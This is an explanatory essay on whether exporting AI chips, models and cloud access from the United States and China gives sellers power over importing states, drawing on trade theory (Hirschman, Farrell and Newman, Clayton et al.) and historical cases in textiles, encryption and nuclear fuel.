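# Competition for AI breakthroughs and the export of AI from leading countries to the rest of the world

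## What it means to export AI, and why it might create dependence

Exporting AI means supplying AI systems, and the hardware and skills behind them, from the countries that develop them to the rest of the world. The United States and China do most of this development. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal counted forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. By his figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. Cluster performance measures how much work linked AI chips can do.

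A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Compute is the chips and data centres that firms use to train and run models. The producer states are the United States and China, whose firms build the frontier models. An importing state is a country that gets most of its advanced AI from these two states.

Many governments and commentators conclude from this lopsided market that buyers will come to depend on sellers, that sellers will gain leverage over buyers, and that exporting AI is therefore a security decision. Whether this follows depends a good deal on what the buyer receives and whether the seller can take it back.

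### What a seller can take back

AI leaves a producer state in at least seven forms.

- Advanced chips are physical goods, and a government has its best hold on them before the sale. Its tool is the export control, a law that requires a licence before a good, a technology or access to it may go to foreigners. The US Commerce Department issued such a rule in November 2026. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, it restricts sales to third-party data centres in arms-embargoed countries and requires licences for five more countries. A chip that already sits in a foreign rack generally keeps working. The seller can withhold its replacement and the next generation.
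- A data centre stays where its builders put it, so the important thing is who runs it. A foreign cloud company can lock out local users. A local operator that owns the machines loses maintenance, software updates and new chips, which hurts more slowly.
- Cloud access is rented compute, and the landlord can end the lease at once. Segal warns that technology firms could cut weaker states off in a dispute over taxation or content moderation.
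- Closed models reach users only as a service. As Brookings describes them, people submit queries and get answers while the inner workings stay with the maker. The maker or its government can stop the service overnight, and in June 2026 a US order led the American company Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide.
- Open-weight models are the opposite case. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and here the maker publishes them. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted defines these as models "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". No recall is possible: developers lose control at publication, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out.
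- Applications, such as software that reads X-rays or answers tax queries, share the fate of the model underneath. An application built on a closed model fails when access ends. One built on downloaded weights carries on, without updates.
- Know-how stays with the people who have learned it. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei has promised training to 300,000 Pakistanis and to another 150,000 people in Africa south of the Sahara, according to Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*. No one can confiscate those skills, though Sharma notes that they attach to one supplier's products.

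Sellers increasingly combine these forms in a full-stack package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. A buyer's control over the package is limited by its control over the part that is easiest to withdraw. For example, a ministry that has a permanent copy of a model but runs it on rented foreign compute can lose the use of it in a day if the provider cuts off access.

Open-weight models can also create dependence, though less obviously. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, accepts that a country can keep a weight file forever, but says the dependence is on "the next release they don't have". A model that was excellent in January may be mediocre by December, and its maker is free to stop publishing new ones. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a shift away from its long-standing support for open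 weights. Licences also give makers some control. The Chinese company Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer its Kimi K3 model, although such a clause binds only where a court will enforce it.

### The argument as five claims

The political conclusion rests on a chain:

1. AI breakthroughs concentrate in a few states.
2. Other states import the results.
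3. Imports create dependence.
4. Dependence gives the supplier influence.
5. Exports therefore become a matter of security and alliances.

Any link can fail while its neighbours hold, so it pays to know in advance what failure would look like.

The claim about concentration would be false if a third state built frontier models of its own, or if followers caught up with each advance almost immediately. Lead time, which is how long a producer has a capability before others can match it, matters because a lead of a few weeks would be worth little to a government. One way to catch up is distillation, which the industry letter quoted by CEPA defines as using one model's outputs to help train or improve another. Published views of the American lead over China differ widely. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese founders who think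 a shortage of compute leaves China roughly two years behind, while CEPA sees the two countries' models approaching parity. If CEPA is right, there are still only two producer states, but neither can sell access to models far ahead of the other's.

Other states would not be importers if they trained their own models on their own hardware, or if they chose to do without advanced AI. Some are trying the first option under the name of sovereign AI, which means national control over some part of AI supply, such as data centres, models or the law that governs them. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* breaks down the model projects in an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 model projects that disclose their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. That is more home production than the claim that other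 states will import AI would suggest. But a state that trains a model from scratch may still do so on imported chips.

A state's dependence on a foreign AI supplier is the loss it would suffer if the supplier stopped serving it, after it had switched to the best substitute. A country that buys all its AI from one firm therefore depends on that firm very little if a near-equal rival is ready to step in. Sharma thinks this describes the present, and calls a ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper". The claim that AI exports create dependence would be false if this remained so, but true if adapted models, software tools and trained engineers tied to one supplier's models accumulated faster than users could move them to another's.

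A country's dependence also varies with how good a substitute it needs. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, separates uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models. Last year's open-weight models would probably be good enough to translate government forms, but they may not be enough to defend a power grid against attackers who have the newest model. The memo also describes two possible futures. In one, a few laboratories pull ahead and an American-led AI stack becomes central to the world economy. In the other, open models stay competitive and most countries have less at stake in the race.

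Influence is harder to establish than dependence. It means that a supplier gets an importing state to act differently because of that dependence, and in most examples it is hard to show that the dependence was the cause. In 2025, Malaysia launched a "sovereign AI" that consisted of the Chinese model DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure. Sharma reads the episode as a display of Washington's leverage, which it was, but that leverage did not necessarily come from AI. The United States has many other ways to press a trading partner, and her account does not separate their effect from that of AI.

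The claim about influence would be false if dependent states did not change their behaviour, or if they could retaliate. A supplier has most power at a chokepoint, which is a point in a supply chain that one state controls and can close to others. But importers may hold chokepoints too. The Stanford memo lists critical minerals, cheap energy for data centres and large markets, and adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before providers diversify away from it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that exporters also lose influence by using it, because each time Washington shows it can end access, foreign governments learn to look elsewhere.

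The last claim both describes how officials treat AI exports and recommends that they do so. The description is easy to support. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the US State Department launched a programme in August 2026 to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies. Officials act on what they expect, so they can treat exports this way whether or not dependence ever develops. The recommendation, however, depends on the earlier claims. It would fail if AI sales followed price and quality across political blocs and no alliance gained or lost by them.

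### Putin, Lee and Horowitz

All five claims were circulating before there were modern chatbots to export. On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin spoke at an event for the start of the Russian school year. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) places the event in the Yaroslavl region and says more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. According to the Associated Press's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017), he said that whoever reaches a breakthrough in AI will come to dominate the world, and that the leader in the field "will be the ruler of the world".

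In the rest of the passage, though, Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. He said that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with every other country "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today" (state-funded outlet RT, quoted in Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). Russia shares nuclear technology largely by building reactors abroad and supplying their fuel, which helps the recipient but also ties it to Russia for decades.

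Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing venture capitalist and former head of Google China, had published a more detailed version that June in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a New York Times essay. He expected software to replace bank tellers, customer service staff and telemarketers, then factory workers and drivers, without creating enough new work. The profits would go to the companies that make and use AI. A government could tax those companies heavily to support displaced workers, but only if it had such companies to tax. Lee thought the United States and China would have nearly all of them, because more data makes a better product, which attracts more users and talent, who in turn produce more data and better products. He thought countries with large, growing populations would be worst off, since their extra people would mostly be displaced workers.

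From this he concluded that most governments would have to bargain with whichever of the two countries supplied most of their AI software. They would let that country's companies keep profiting from their users in exchange for welfare subsidies. Each would become an "economic dependent", and alliances would shift as a result. He later used stronger language. In an interview reported in Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution*, he said that people in countries without AI firms become "data points" for foreign software. CNAS's *Vassals vs. Rivals* (2023) quotes him as saying by 2018 that some countries had "no choice but to become a vassal state".

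Lee's dependence differs somewhat from the kind defined above, because his importing state fears losing a subsidy more than losing a model. His prediction also requires mass unemployment and assumes that a government cannot tax foreign AI companies on what they earn from its citizens. Not taxing them is at least partly a choice. A state could levy the tax and risk the company leaving, and the harm from that would depend on whether a decent substitute exists. Open weights also complicate the loop, because a firm that gives its model away doesn't automatically get data from people who run it on their own machines. CNAS objected in 2023 that competition already looked less two-sided than Lee had described.

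In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from Putin's line but doubts that leadership in AI would last. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a technology that enables many others, and asks how quickly it would spread. Under his theory of "adoption capacity", that depends on the cost of each unit, whether the technology has commercial uses, and how much an organisation must change to use it. Technologies with commercial uses spread faster because companies sell them abroad and rivals copy them. Trained algorithms are software, which is easy to transfer and needs far less computing power to run than to create. If military AI grew out of commercial AI, first-mover advantages would therefore shrink. The contest would involve many countries and look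 more like the late nineteenth-century rivalry over steel and chemicals than the space race.

Horowitz also set out the opposite case. Military AI might have no commercial counterpart, or computing might be too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries. Export policy would matter most under these conditions, because advances would reach others only by deliberate means such as trade, agreements between governments or espionage.

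Both of his scenarios have come partly true. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure at roughly $725 billion for 2026, a sum few states could afford. Meanwhile, anyone can download some of the models that expensive training runs produce. Forecasts that predicted only the spread of AI have proved less accurate. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) argued in *AI and Geopolitics* that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that computing power was widely available to companies large and small. Segal's cluster figures, from less than two years later, are hard to reconcile with that view.

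### Positions in 2026

American writers mostly agree that exports matter but disagree about which to allow. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, would export compute to countries other than China. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, would spread American technology until the rest of the world "gets hooked". Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the US government to run its export programme as economic statecraft and stop approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that denying exports pushes buyers towards Chinese open models. An essay in Just Security likewise concedes that controls buy time but argues that they no longer decide who leads. IAPP observes that China's government presents open models as a global public good. Cheung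 and Wang nevertheless see it moving towards a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive models stay in China. According to the Stanford memo, importing governments rarely seek self-sufficiency. They want assured access to foreign AI and a domestic fallback in case they lose that access. Segal is unsure whether the more ambitious aim, control of a country's own AI stack, is realistic. He thinks middle powers would never catch up if models kept needing huge amounts of energy, compute and capital and could also speed up their own improvement.

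### What would count as evidence

Test scores, release dates and chip counts help show who leads and for how long. Trade statistics and usage logs help show who imports from whom, but they miss a lot, because customs offices don't record downloads of model weights and one platform's logs cover only that platform's customers. The best evidence on dependence comes from cases where a supplier stops supplying, which show what users switch to and what they lose. Contracts show what sellers ask for in return, but a signed concession is evidence of influence only if the buyer would otherwise have refused it. Tests of whether a model's answers favour its maker's country, together with surveys of its users, could detect an influence on opinion that no contract mentions. Records of who shares AI with security partners, and on what terms, help show how exports relate to alliances. Theory can help identify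 the conditions under which a sale should give the seller power. Exports of frontier models are only a few years old, so evidence on long-run outcomes has to come from older technologies. Sharma's comparison with Huawei's telecoms networks, for example, spans two decades.

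## Theory: when selling technology gives power over the buyer

Most sales give the seller no power over the buyer. If a shoe exporter refuses to serve a country, importers there buy shoes from someone else at about the same price, and the exporter loses a customer. Economists and political scientists have tried since the 1940s to work out when a seller does gain power. Most of their theories are about trade in goods or international payments, so they need some adjusting to fit AI.

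### Hirschman and the uneven cost of stopping trade

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any sovereign state can halt its trade with another. This is usually a poor threat because it hurts both sides, but it becomes a good one when it would hurt the partner more and the partner can't easily find another supplier or market. Hirschman called the resulting power the "influence effect" of trade. He distinguished it from the "supply effect", the strength a country draws from the imports themselves, such as fuel and metals it could use in a war.

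Buying AI benefits a country but also gives the seller some power over it. If supply stopped, the country would lose roughly what it gains from buying, minus whatever the next-best supplier could offer. A seller of mediocre AI therefore has little to threaten with, and a buyer can't remove the danger without giving up some of the benefit.

The relationship is lopsided when the buyer is small, because a small country might buy nearly all its cloud computing from American companies and still provide a tiny fraction of their sales. Hirschman thought such countries should avoid trading too heavily with any one great power. He also devised a measure of concentration, the sum of squared shares, which competition authorities still use as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

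The book received little attention at first. Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, recalls that it got one brief summary in a political science journal and that economists rarely cited it. It is now a founding text of "geoeconomics", the study of how states use economic ties for political ends. David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton are among those testing its predictions. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They also find that when one country gains this kind of power over another, the two negotiate more as a result. This is some evidence that dependence changes behaviour, though negotiations don't necessarily produce concessions.

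In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman criticised his earlier work for analysing only the imbalance between a large country and one that depends on it. The large country has many partners and gives each of them little attention, while the dependent country may think about the relationship constantly and so may work harder to escape it than the large country works to maintain it.

### Farrell and Newman: control of a hub

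Hirschman mostly analysed pairs of countries. But payments and data move through networks, where the important relationship may be with a third party that both sides use. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, start from the observation that many networks grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than other nodes. Several of the world economy's hubs are in the United States.

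A state that controls a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. They specify that, besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs effective legal authority over the firms that run it, and domestic institutions and norms that permit this use. A government whose courts forbid it to read private traffic, for example, can watch less than the hub's location would allow.

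Farrell and Newman's opening example of exclusion is Iran. In May 2018 the United States left the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed sanctions. Many of the penalties, they point out, fell on foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. Those firms had to take the penalties seriously because so much of world finance runs through America. European governments protested, but their firms still had to choose between Iran and the American financial system. Farrell and Newman's example of surveillance is the internet. According to Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, they argue that the United States gained the power to observe other states from its near-monopoly on internet information flows.

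A closed model could let its maker's government watch foreign users or cut them off, because every query goes to machines over which that government may have legal authority. A foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating positions with such a model has reason to worry about being watched even if it never expects to be cut off. The ministry avoids both risks if it runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

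The analogy with payments is imperfect, because a bank joins a payment system to reach the other banks in it, while a chatbot user gains much less from having neighbours who use the same one. AI has some network effects, as when programmers build tools around a popular model, but the stronger force is probably economies of scale: a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over hundreds of millions of users. Economies of scale also favour large suppliers, but they don't tie users to one another as payment systems do, so a user who finds a cheaper model can often switch without waiting for others to switch too.

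### What the powerful state maximises

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a mathematical model with one powerful state, the "hegemon", and many other countries. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms, and can't change them later. Then the hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the firm keeps access to the hegemon's products only if it meets the hegemon's demands. Finally, everyone produces and consumes.

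Let V be the firm's profit if it keeps access, before it pays for whatever the hegemon demands. Let V₀ be its profit if it loses access and makes the best of the alternatives, and let T be the cost of the demands. The firm accepts if

V − T ≥ V₀.

The hegemon raises its demands until the firm is only just willing to accept, at which point T = V − V₀. It therefore tries to maximise the gap between the firm's payoff from being in and its payoff from being out. The demand may be for money, a trade restriction or a political concession.

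The gap is close to dependence as defined earlier, the loss that remains after turning to the best substitute. In this model, dependence automatically gives the hegemon influence, because firms always believe its threat and it always gets what it demands. Whether real suppliers can turn dependence into influence is an empirical question.

A hegemon can widen the gap by improving its own product (raising V) or by making the alternatives worse (lowering V₀). Where there are economies of scale, a single policy does both, since each customer who joins the hegemon's system leaves the local rival smaller and less efficient. A hegemon may therefore prefer to subsidise its exports so that foreign competitors never reach an efficient size, whereas ordinary trade advice tells an exporter with market power to hold back sales and raise the price. Clayton and colleagues think such subsidies could be rational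 for China in manufacturing. The same reasoning is behind the American proposals to get the world "hooked" on American AI.

Firms are often easier to coerce than governments. A local cloud company might agree to drop Chinese chips to keep its American ones, without considering the bargaining power its country loses as a result. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), a companion paper by the same three economists, analyses the hegemon's choice between pressing firms and pressing their government. The hegemon profits from pressing firms because it gains the difference between what an action costs the firm and what it is worth to the hegemon. It gives up some of that advantage if it presses the government instead, but it may reach firms over which it has little direct power.

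Threats also work better in combination. The earlier paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, attributes the hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across unrelated economic relationships. A buyer that would resist a threat to cut off AI alone may give way if it could also lose finance and export markets. This makes it hard in practice to isolate the influence that comes from AI, as the Malaysian retraction in 2025 illustrates.

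### A worked example

The size of the gap depends on the supplier's market share and on how easily buyers can replace that supplier. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any actual country.

Suppose that AI makes up 2 percent of all costs in an economy, and that suppliers with a share w of the country's AI spending withdraw together. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers. If s is 3, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's relative price reduces its relative sales by about 3 percent. Clayton and colleagues use a standard formula from trade economics to find the effect on price:

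1. The price P of a unit of useful AI service depends on what all the suppliers offer. In the formula, P^(1−s) is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each supplier's part of that sum equals its share of spending.
2. When suppliers with share w leave, a fraction 1−w of the sum remains. The new price is therefore P multiplied by (1−w)^(−1/(s−1)).
3. With s = 3 and w = 0.95, the factor is 0.05^(−1/2), or about 4.47. Getting the same useful work out of AI now costs about four and a half times as much, even if the remaining suppliers keep their list prices.
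4. If buyers respond by using less AI, so that it stays at 2 percent of their costs, total costs rise by a factor of 4.47^0.02, or about 1.030. That is an increase of 3.0 percent.
5. With w = 0.70, the price factor is 0.30^(−1/2), or about 1.83, and total costs rise by about 1.2 percent.

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Share that withdraws | Price of AI services multiplies by | Total costs rise by |
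|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.41 | 0.7% |
| 70% | 1.83 | 1.2% |
| 85% | 2.58 | 1.9% |
| 95% | 4.47 | 3.0% |
| 99% | 10.00 | 4.7% |

Power rises more than proportionally with the seller's share because it depends on how much supply is left from other sellers. Raising the share from 50 to 70 percent adds about half a point to the damage. Raising it from 85 to 95 percent adds more than a full point, since the remaining supply falls by two-thirds, from 15 percent to 5. At 100 percent the formula gives an infinite price.

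Clayton and colleagues find this pattern in finance. In their data for 2019, the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that a country buys. Financial services are also hard to replace. Clayton and colleagues set s at 1.78 for finance and at 6 for other goods and services. Under the formula, if suppliers with 90 percent of the market withdrew, the price would rise to about 19 times its previous level for finance and about 1.6 times for other goods and services. This helps explain why the United States uses financial sanctions so often.

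They give no elasticity for AI, and the result is sensitive to it. Withdrawing 95 percent of supply would raise total costs by about 8 percent with their elasticity for finance, but by 1.2 percent with their elasticity for other goods. AI's share of total costs matters at least as much. If it grew from 2 to 10 percent, the increase in total costs in the main example would be about 16 percent. A supplier's leverage therefore depends partly on how extensively the buyer uses AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding emphasises this kind of spread in his work on earlier technologies.

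### What the formula leaves out

A 3 percent cost increase is painful but hardly enough to make a government change sides, so on these numbers AI looks like a modest source of power. But the formula probably understates the danger, for several reasons.

The formula assumes that buyers have already finished switching. Clayton and colleagues say they are measuring the medium run, in which firms can fully change what they buy but can't build a new industry. In the first weeks after a cut-off, a hospital or tax office may have no working replacement, because staff have to test the new model, rewrite the software around it and get it approved. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their old prices, which would be hard if they were short of chips.

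Some users can't cut back either. Step 4 assumes that users buy less AI as it becomes more expensive. If they needed the same amount as before, the 95 percent withdrawal would raise total costs by 6.9 percent instead of 3.0. Averages also don't show which services would do the most harm if they failed. An electricity grid accounts for a small part of national spending, but a blackout would do far more damage than the grid operator's software bill suggests. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related point about the materials and machines behind AI chips. Each is such a small part of the final cost that a higher price barely matters, and the main threat is losing the input altogether.

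Security uses fit the formula worst, because a second-best model can still produce a useful translation but may fail completely as a defence against an attacker with the best model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports a July 2026 assessment by British and American government institutes of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. On 41 tasks that involved attacking recent flaws in a web browser's engine, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe result, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on about twenty. Defence is a different task from attack, but a single elasticity for all uses of AI would miss such a gap. Woodward and Rogoyski add that basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful intrusions, so the exposure lies mostly in the future.

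### Why buyers diversify in advance

In the model, governments expect the hegemon to take the whole gap and leave their firms with V₀. They therefore try to raise V₀ before the hegemon makes a threat, by supporting a domestic alternative or limiting the use of the foreign product.

In the simplest version of the model, each country's best policy is to ban the hegemon's service, because the hegemon would take all the gains from its use and every purchase weakens the home alternative. If every country does this, the hegemon loses all its power, and the other countries end up poorer than if no hegemon had existed. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark. In their general model, countries also move away from the hegemon, but they don't separate from it completely.

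But their analysis doesn't justify protecting everything. If a country's policies had no effect on market prices or on how good the alternatives are, its best response would be to do nothing. Support for a national AI model therefore makes sense as protection against coercion only if it leaves the country with a better fallback than it would otherwise have, and paying for a model that nobody uses does not raise V₀.

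Modest diversification can substantially reduce the dominant suppliers' power, because the last points of market share give them so much of it. In the worked example, if their share falls from 95 to 85 percent, the damage they can threaten falls by more than a third, from 3.0 to 1.9 percent of costs. Clayton and colleagues argue that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the pressure if an alternative provider has a tenth of the market. That share is too small to give the new provider much leverage of its own.

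### The commitment problem

A seller that can cut off supply has trouble convincing buyers that it won't. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The buyer can choose among suppliers before the purchase, but afterwards it has trained its staff and built its systems around one of them, and that seller can demand more. A buyer who foresees this will buy less, so the power to coerce reduces the seller's sales.

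Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon can do better by limiting what it takes from other countries. Suppose it commits to taking only a small fraction of V, regardless of how much it could extort. Other countries then use its services as much as they would if there were no hegemon, and keep more than V₀. The hegemon collects a small part of a large gain, whereas without the commitment it would collect nothing. The fraction must be above zero to bring in revenue, but small enough that buyers don't go back to protecting themselves. Clayton and colleagues suggest that institutions like the World Trade Organization can help a powerful state make such a commitment, even when the rules bind only that state.

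But the model assumes that the hegemon can make a binding promise, which is difficult for AI. A company can sign a long contract with a foreign ministry, but its own government isn't a party to the contract and may order the company to cut off access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when this happened in June 2026, business and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They conclude that a producer state can withdraw access "in days, without notice, and without regard to alliances". Among other measures, they recommend that importing states negotiate guarantees of access. A guarantee between governments would be stronger than a company's contract, although a later administration could still break it.

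The most believable promise is to hand over something the seller can't take back, such as chips or a copy of the weights. The seller gives up some control, but the buyer has one less reason to buy elsewhere.

Each threat makes the problem worse because it alerts even buyers the seller had no intention of threatening, as Graylin and Rosenwasser argue of American export controls. Mathematically, a dominant seller loses the most power from the first customers to find an alternative. One reason governments still make threats is that buyers need years to build substitutes, so a threat that catches them unprepared can win a concession now, while the loss of power falls on whoever is in office later. Clayton and colleagues also suspect that the United States and China have both become less committed to the old trading rules, and that this has contributed to the recent increase in threats.

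### Limits on the seller

A threat is weaker if the seller can't afford to carry it out. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, most frontier AI companies have a ratio of debt to income that few other industries would tolerate. Companies with that much debt need their foreign customers. Clayton and colleagues' model leaves this out by having the hegemon threaten one tiny firm at a time, so that carrying out a threat costs it nothing. Cutting off a large country would be expensive. But the government gives the order, and the company takes most of the loss. In June 2026 Anthropic had to shut out its American customers along with foreign ones, because it couldn't quickly separate the two. The prospect of lost sales didn't prevent the order, though one episode can't show how often it would.

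Rival sellers are a stronger limit on the seller's power. The model has a single hegemon, and competition between several is left for future work. With two sellers of nearly equal quality, V₀ is what the buyer could get from the other seller, and the gap almost disappears. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India exploit their position between the United States and China. They delay commitments, align with one side only on some matters, and act as go-betweens on rules and standards. All three have unusual technical capacity, so poorer countries may find this harder to copy.

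Rivalry between sellers protects a buyer only while the buyer can use both. A hegemon can make exclusivity part of its offer, and in the model it demands, among other things, that the buyer use alternatives less. The two producer states might also withhold the same technology. If Washington restricts its most capable models and Beijing keeps its most sensitive ones at home, competition between them doesn't help a third country that wants either.

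Published weights set a minimum for V₀, since nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. In the worked example, w can't reach 100 percent while people run such models on their own hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski find this hedge both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. But the hedge doesn't reduce the need for hardware. Akimitsu's concentration index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, is about 1,150 for the use of frontier models but 8,100 for the advanced packaging of AI chips and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

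Those scores count companies, but export controls apply to all the companies under one government at once. If the dozen or so providers of frontier models are mostly American and Chinese, two governments control most of a market that looks competitive on the index. In hardware, a few companies dominate, but they are under different governments. The leading packaging firm is Taiwanese and the sole maker of the most advanced printing machines is Dutch, so Washington needs other governments' cooperation to use these chokepoints.

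## History: earlier technologies sold abroad

For at least three centuries, states have tried to gain political benefits from their technology by refusing to sell it or by attaching conditions to sales. The historical record is uneven, and historians write more about dramatic cut-offs than about ordinary trade. But the record is relevant to two questions the theory leaves open, which are how often sellers turn buyers' dependence into influence and how long buyers need to end that dependence.

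### Textile machinery

In the late eighteenth century Britain had the best cotton-spinning machinery in the world. From 1774 Parliament banned the export of textile machines, and later of models and drawings. An older law forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English mill, sailed for America anyway in 1789 and was spinning cotton by water power in Rhode Island the next year, with machines he had reconstructed from memory. Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills around 1811 and then worked with a mechanic to build a power loom in Massachusetts. Parliament let artisans leave from 1824 and dropped the machinery ban in 1843, partly because machine makers wanted to sell abroad.

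After that, Lancashire firms equipped mills across Europe and Asia. Their customers did not become dependent on them, because a loom keeps running without its maker's consent and a good workshop can copy the parts. Japan started with British machines, but in 1929 Platt Brothers, one of the leading Lancashire machine makers, bought rights to a Japanese automatic loom. By 1933 Japan was exporting more cotton cloth than Britain.

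Owning the machines did not guarantee high productivity. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculated in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987) that around 1910 one New England mill worker did as much work as nearly six in India, China or Japan. He found that differences in technology did not explain the gap.

### Encryption

The United States had a similar but faster experience with software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and American law long classed it as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies could not easily export products with keys longer than 40 bits, while Americans could buy products with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. That was already too few in 1995, when the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export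 version of the Netscape browser in about eight days.

The US government wanted to be able to read foreign communications, and for some years it partly succeeded. The export edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, gave the US National Security Agency 24 of the 64 bits in each encryption key, so the agency had to guess only the other 40. Users in the Swedish government learned of this in 1997.

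Buyers could easily avoid the export limits because the mathematics was public. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Supporters of PGP, a popular program for encrypting email, sent its source code abroad as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and volunteers scanned it back into a computer. American software firms complained that the limits lost them sales and achieved nothing, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of them. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak keys made for export, including the server for the NSA's public website.

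Companies still evade export controls on software, now often by using foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) describes how this happened with spyware. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports, but some states never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and vendors set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. The Atlantic Council sees the same weakness in American AI controls, because a Chinese company that Washington regards as a threat can buy access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

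### Reactors and nuclear fuel

Nuclear power is a better test of whether selling a technology abroad brings influence, because a reactor needs fuel for as long as it runs. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology, which became the Atoms for Peace programme. The United States then supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, training and enriched uranium, and in return those countries promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections. For years the United States was almost the only Western source of the enriched uranium that its reactor designs require.

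This gave Washington leverage, at least over governments that also needed it for other things. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, after American officials threatened the financing of its next reactor and raised doubts about the wider security relationship. American pressure had much less effect on India, which in 1974 had tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Congress passed a law in 1978 that in effect cut off American fuel for India's Tarapur power station unless India opened all its nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, France took over the fuel supply in 1982, and India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The contrast fits the argument of Clayton and colleagues that threats work better in combination. American troops were defending South Korea, which gave it a reason to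 give way that India didn't have.

Suppliers sometimes drove buyers away without meaning to threaten anyone. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants had no spare capacity. European governments had already started two enrichment ventures, Urenco and Eurodif, and the American decision made the case for them much stronger. Some customers eventually became competitors. South Korea opened its first power reactor, an American one, in 1978 and sold reactors to the United Arab Emirates in 2009. Atoms for Peace also had an effect that its designers hadn't wanted. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

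Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, now sells something closer to a full-stack package. It agreed to finance, own and operate the Akkuyu plant in Turkey, and Turkey agreed to buy part of the electricity at a fixed price for 15 years. Russia also offered a $25 billion loan for Egypt's first nuclear power station. Such contracts tie the parties together for most of a century, counting fuel, repairs and dismantling.

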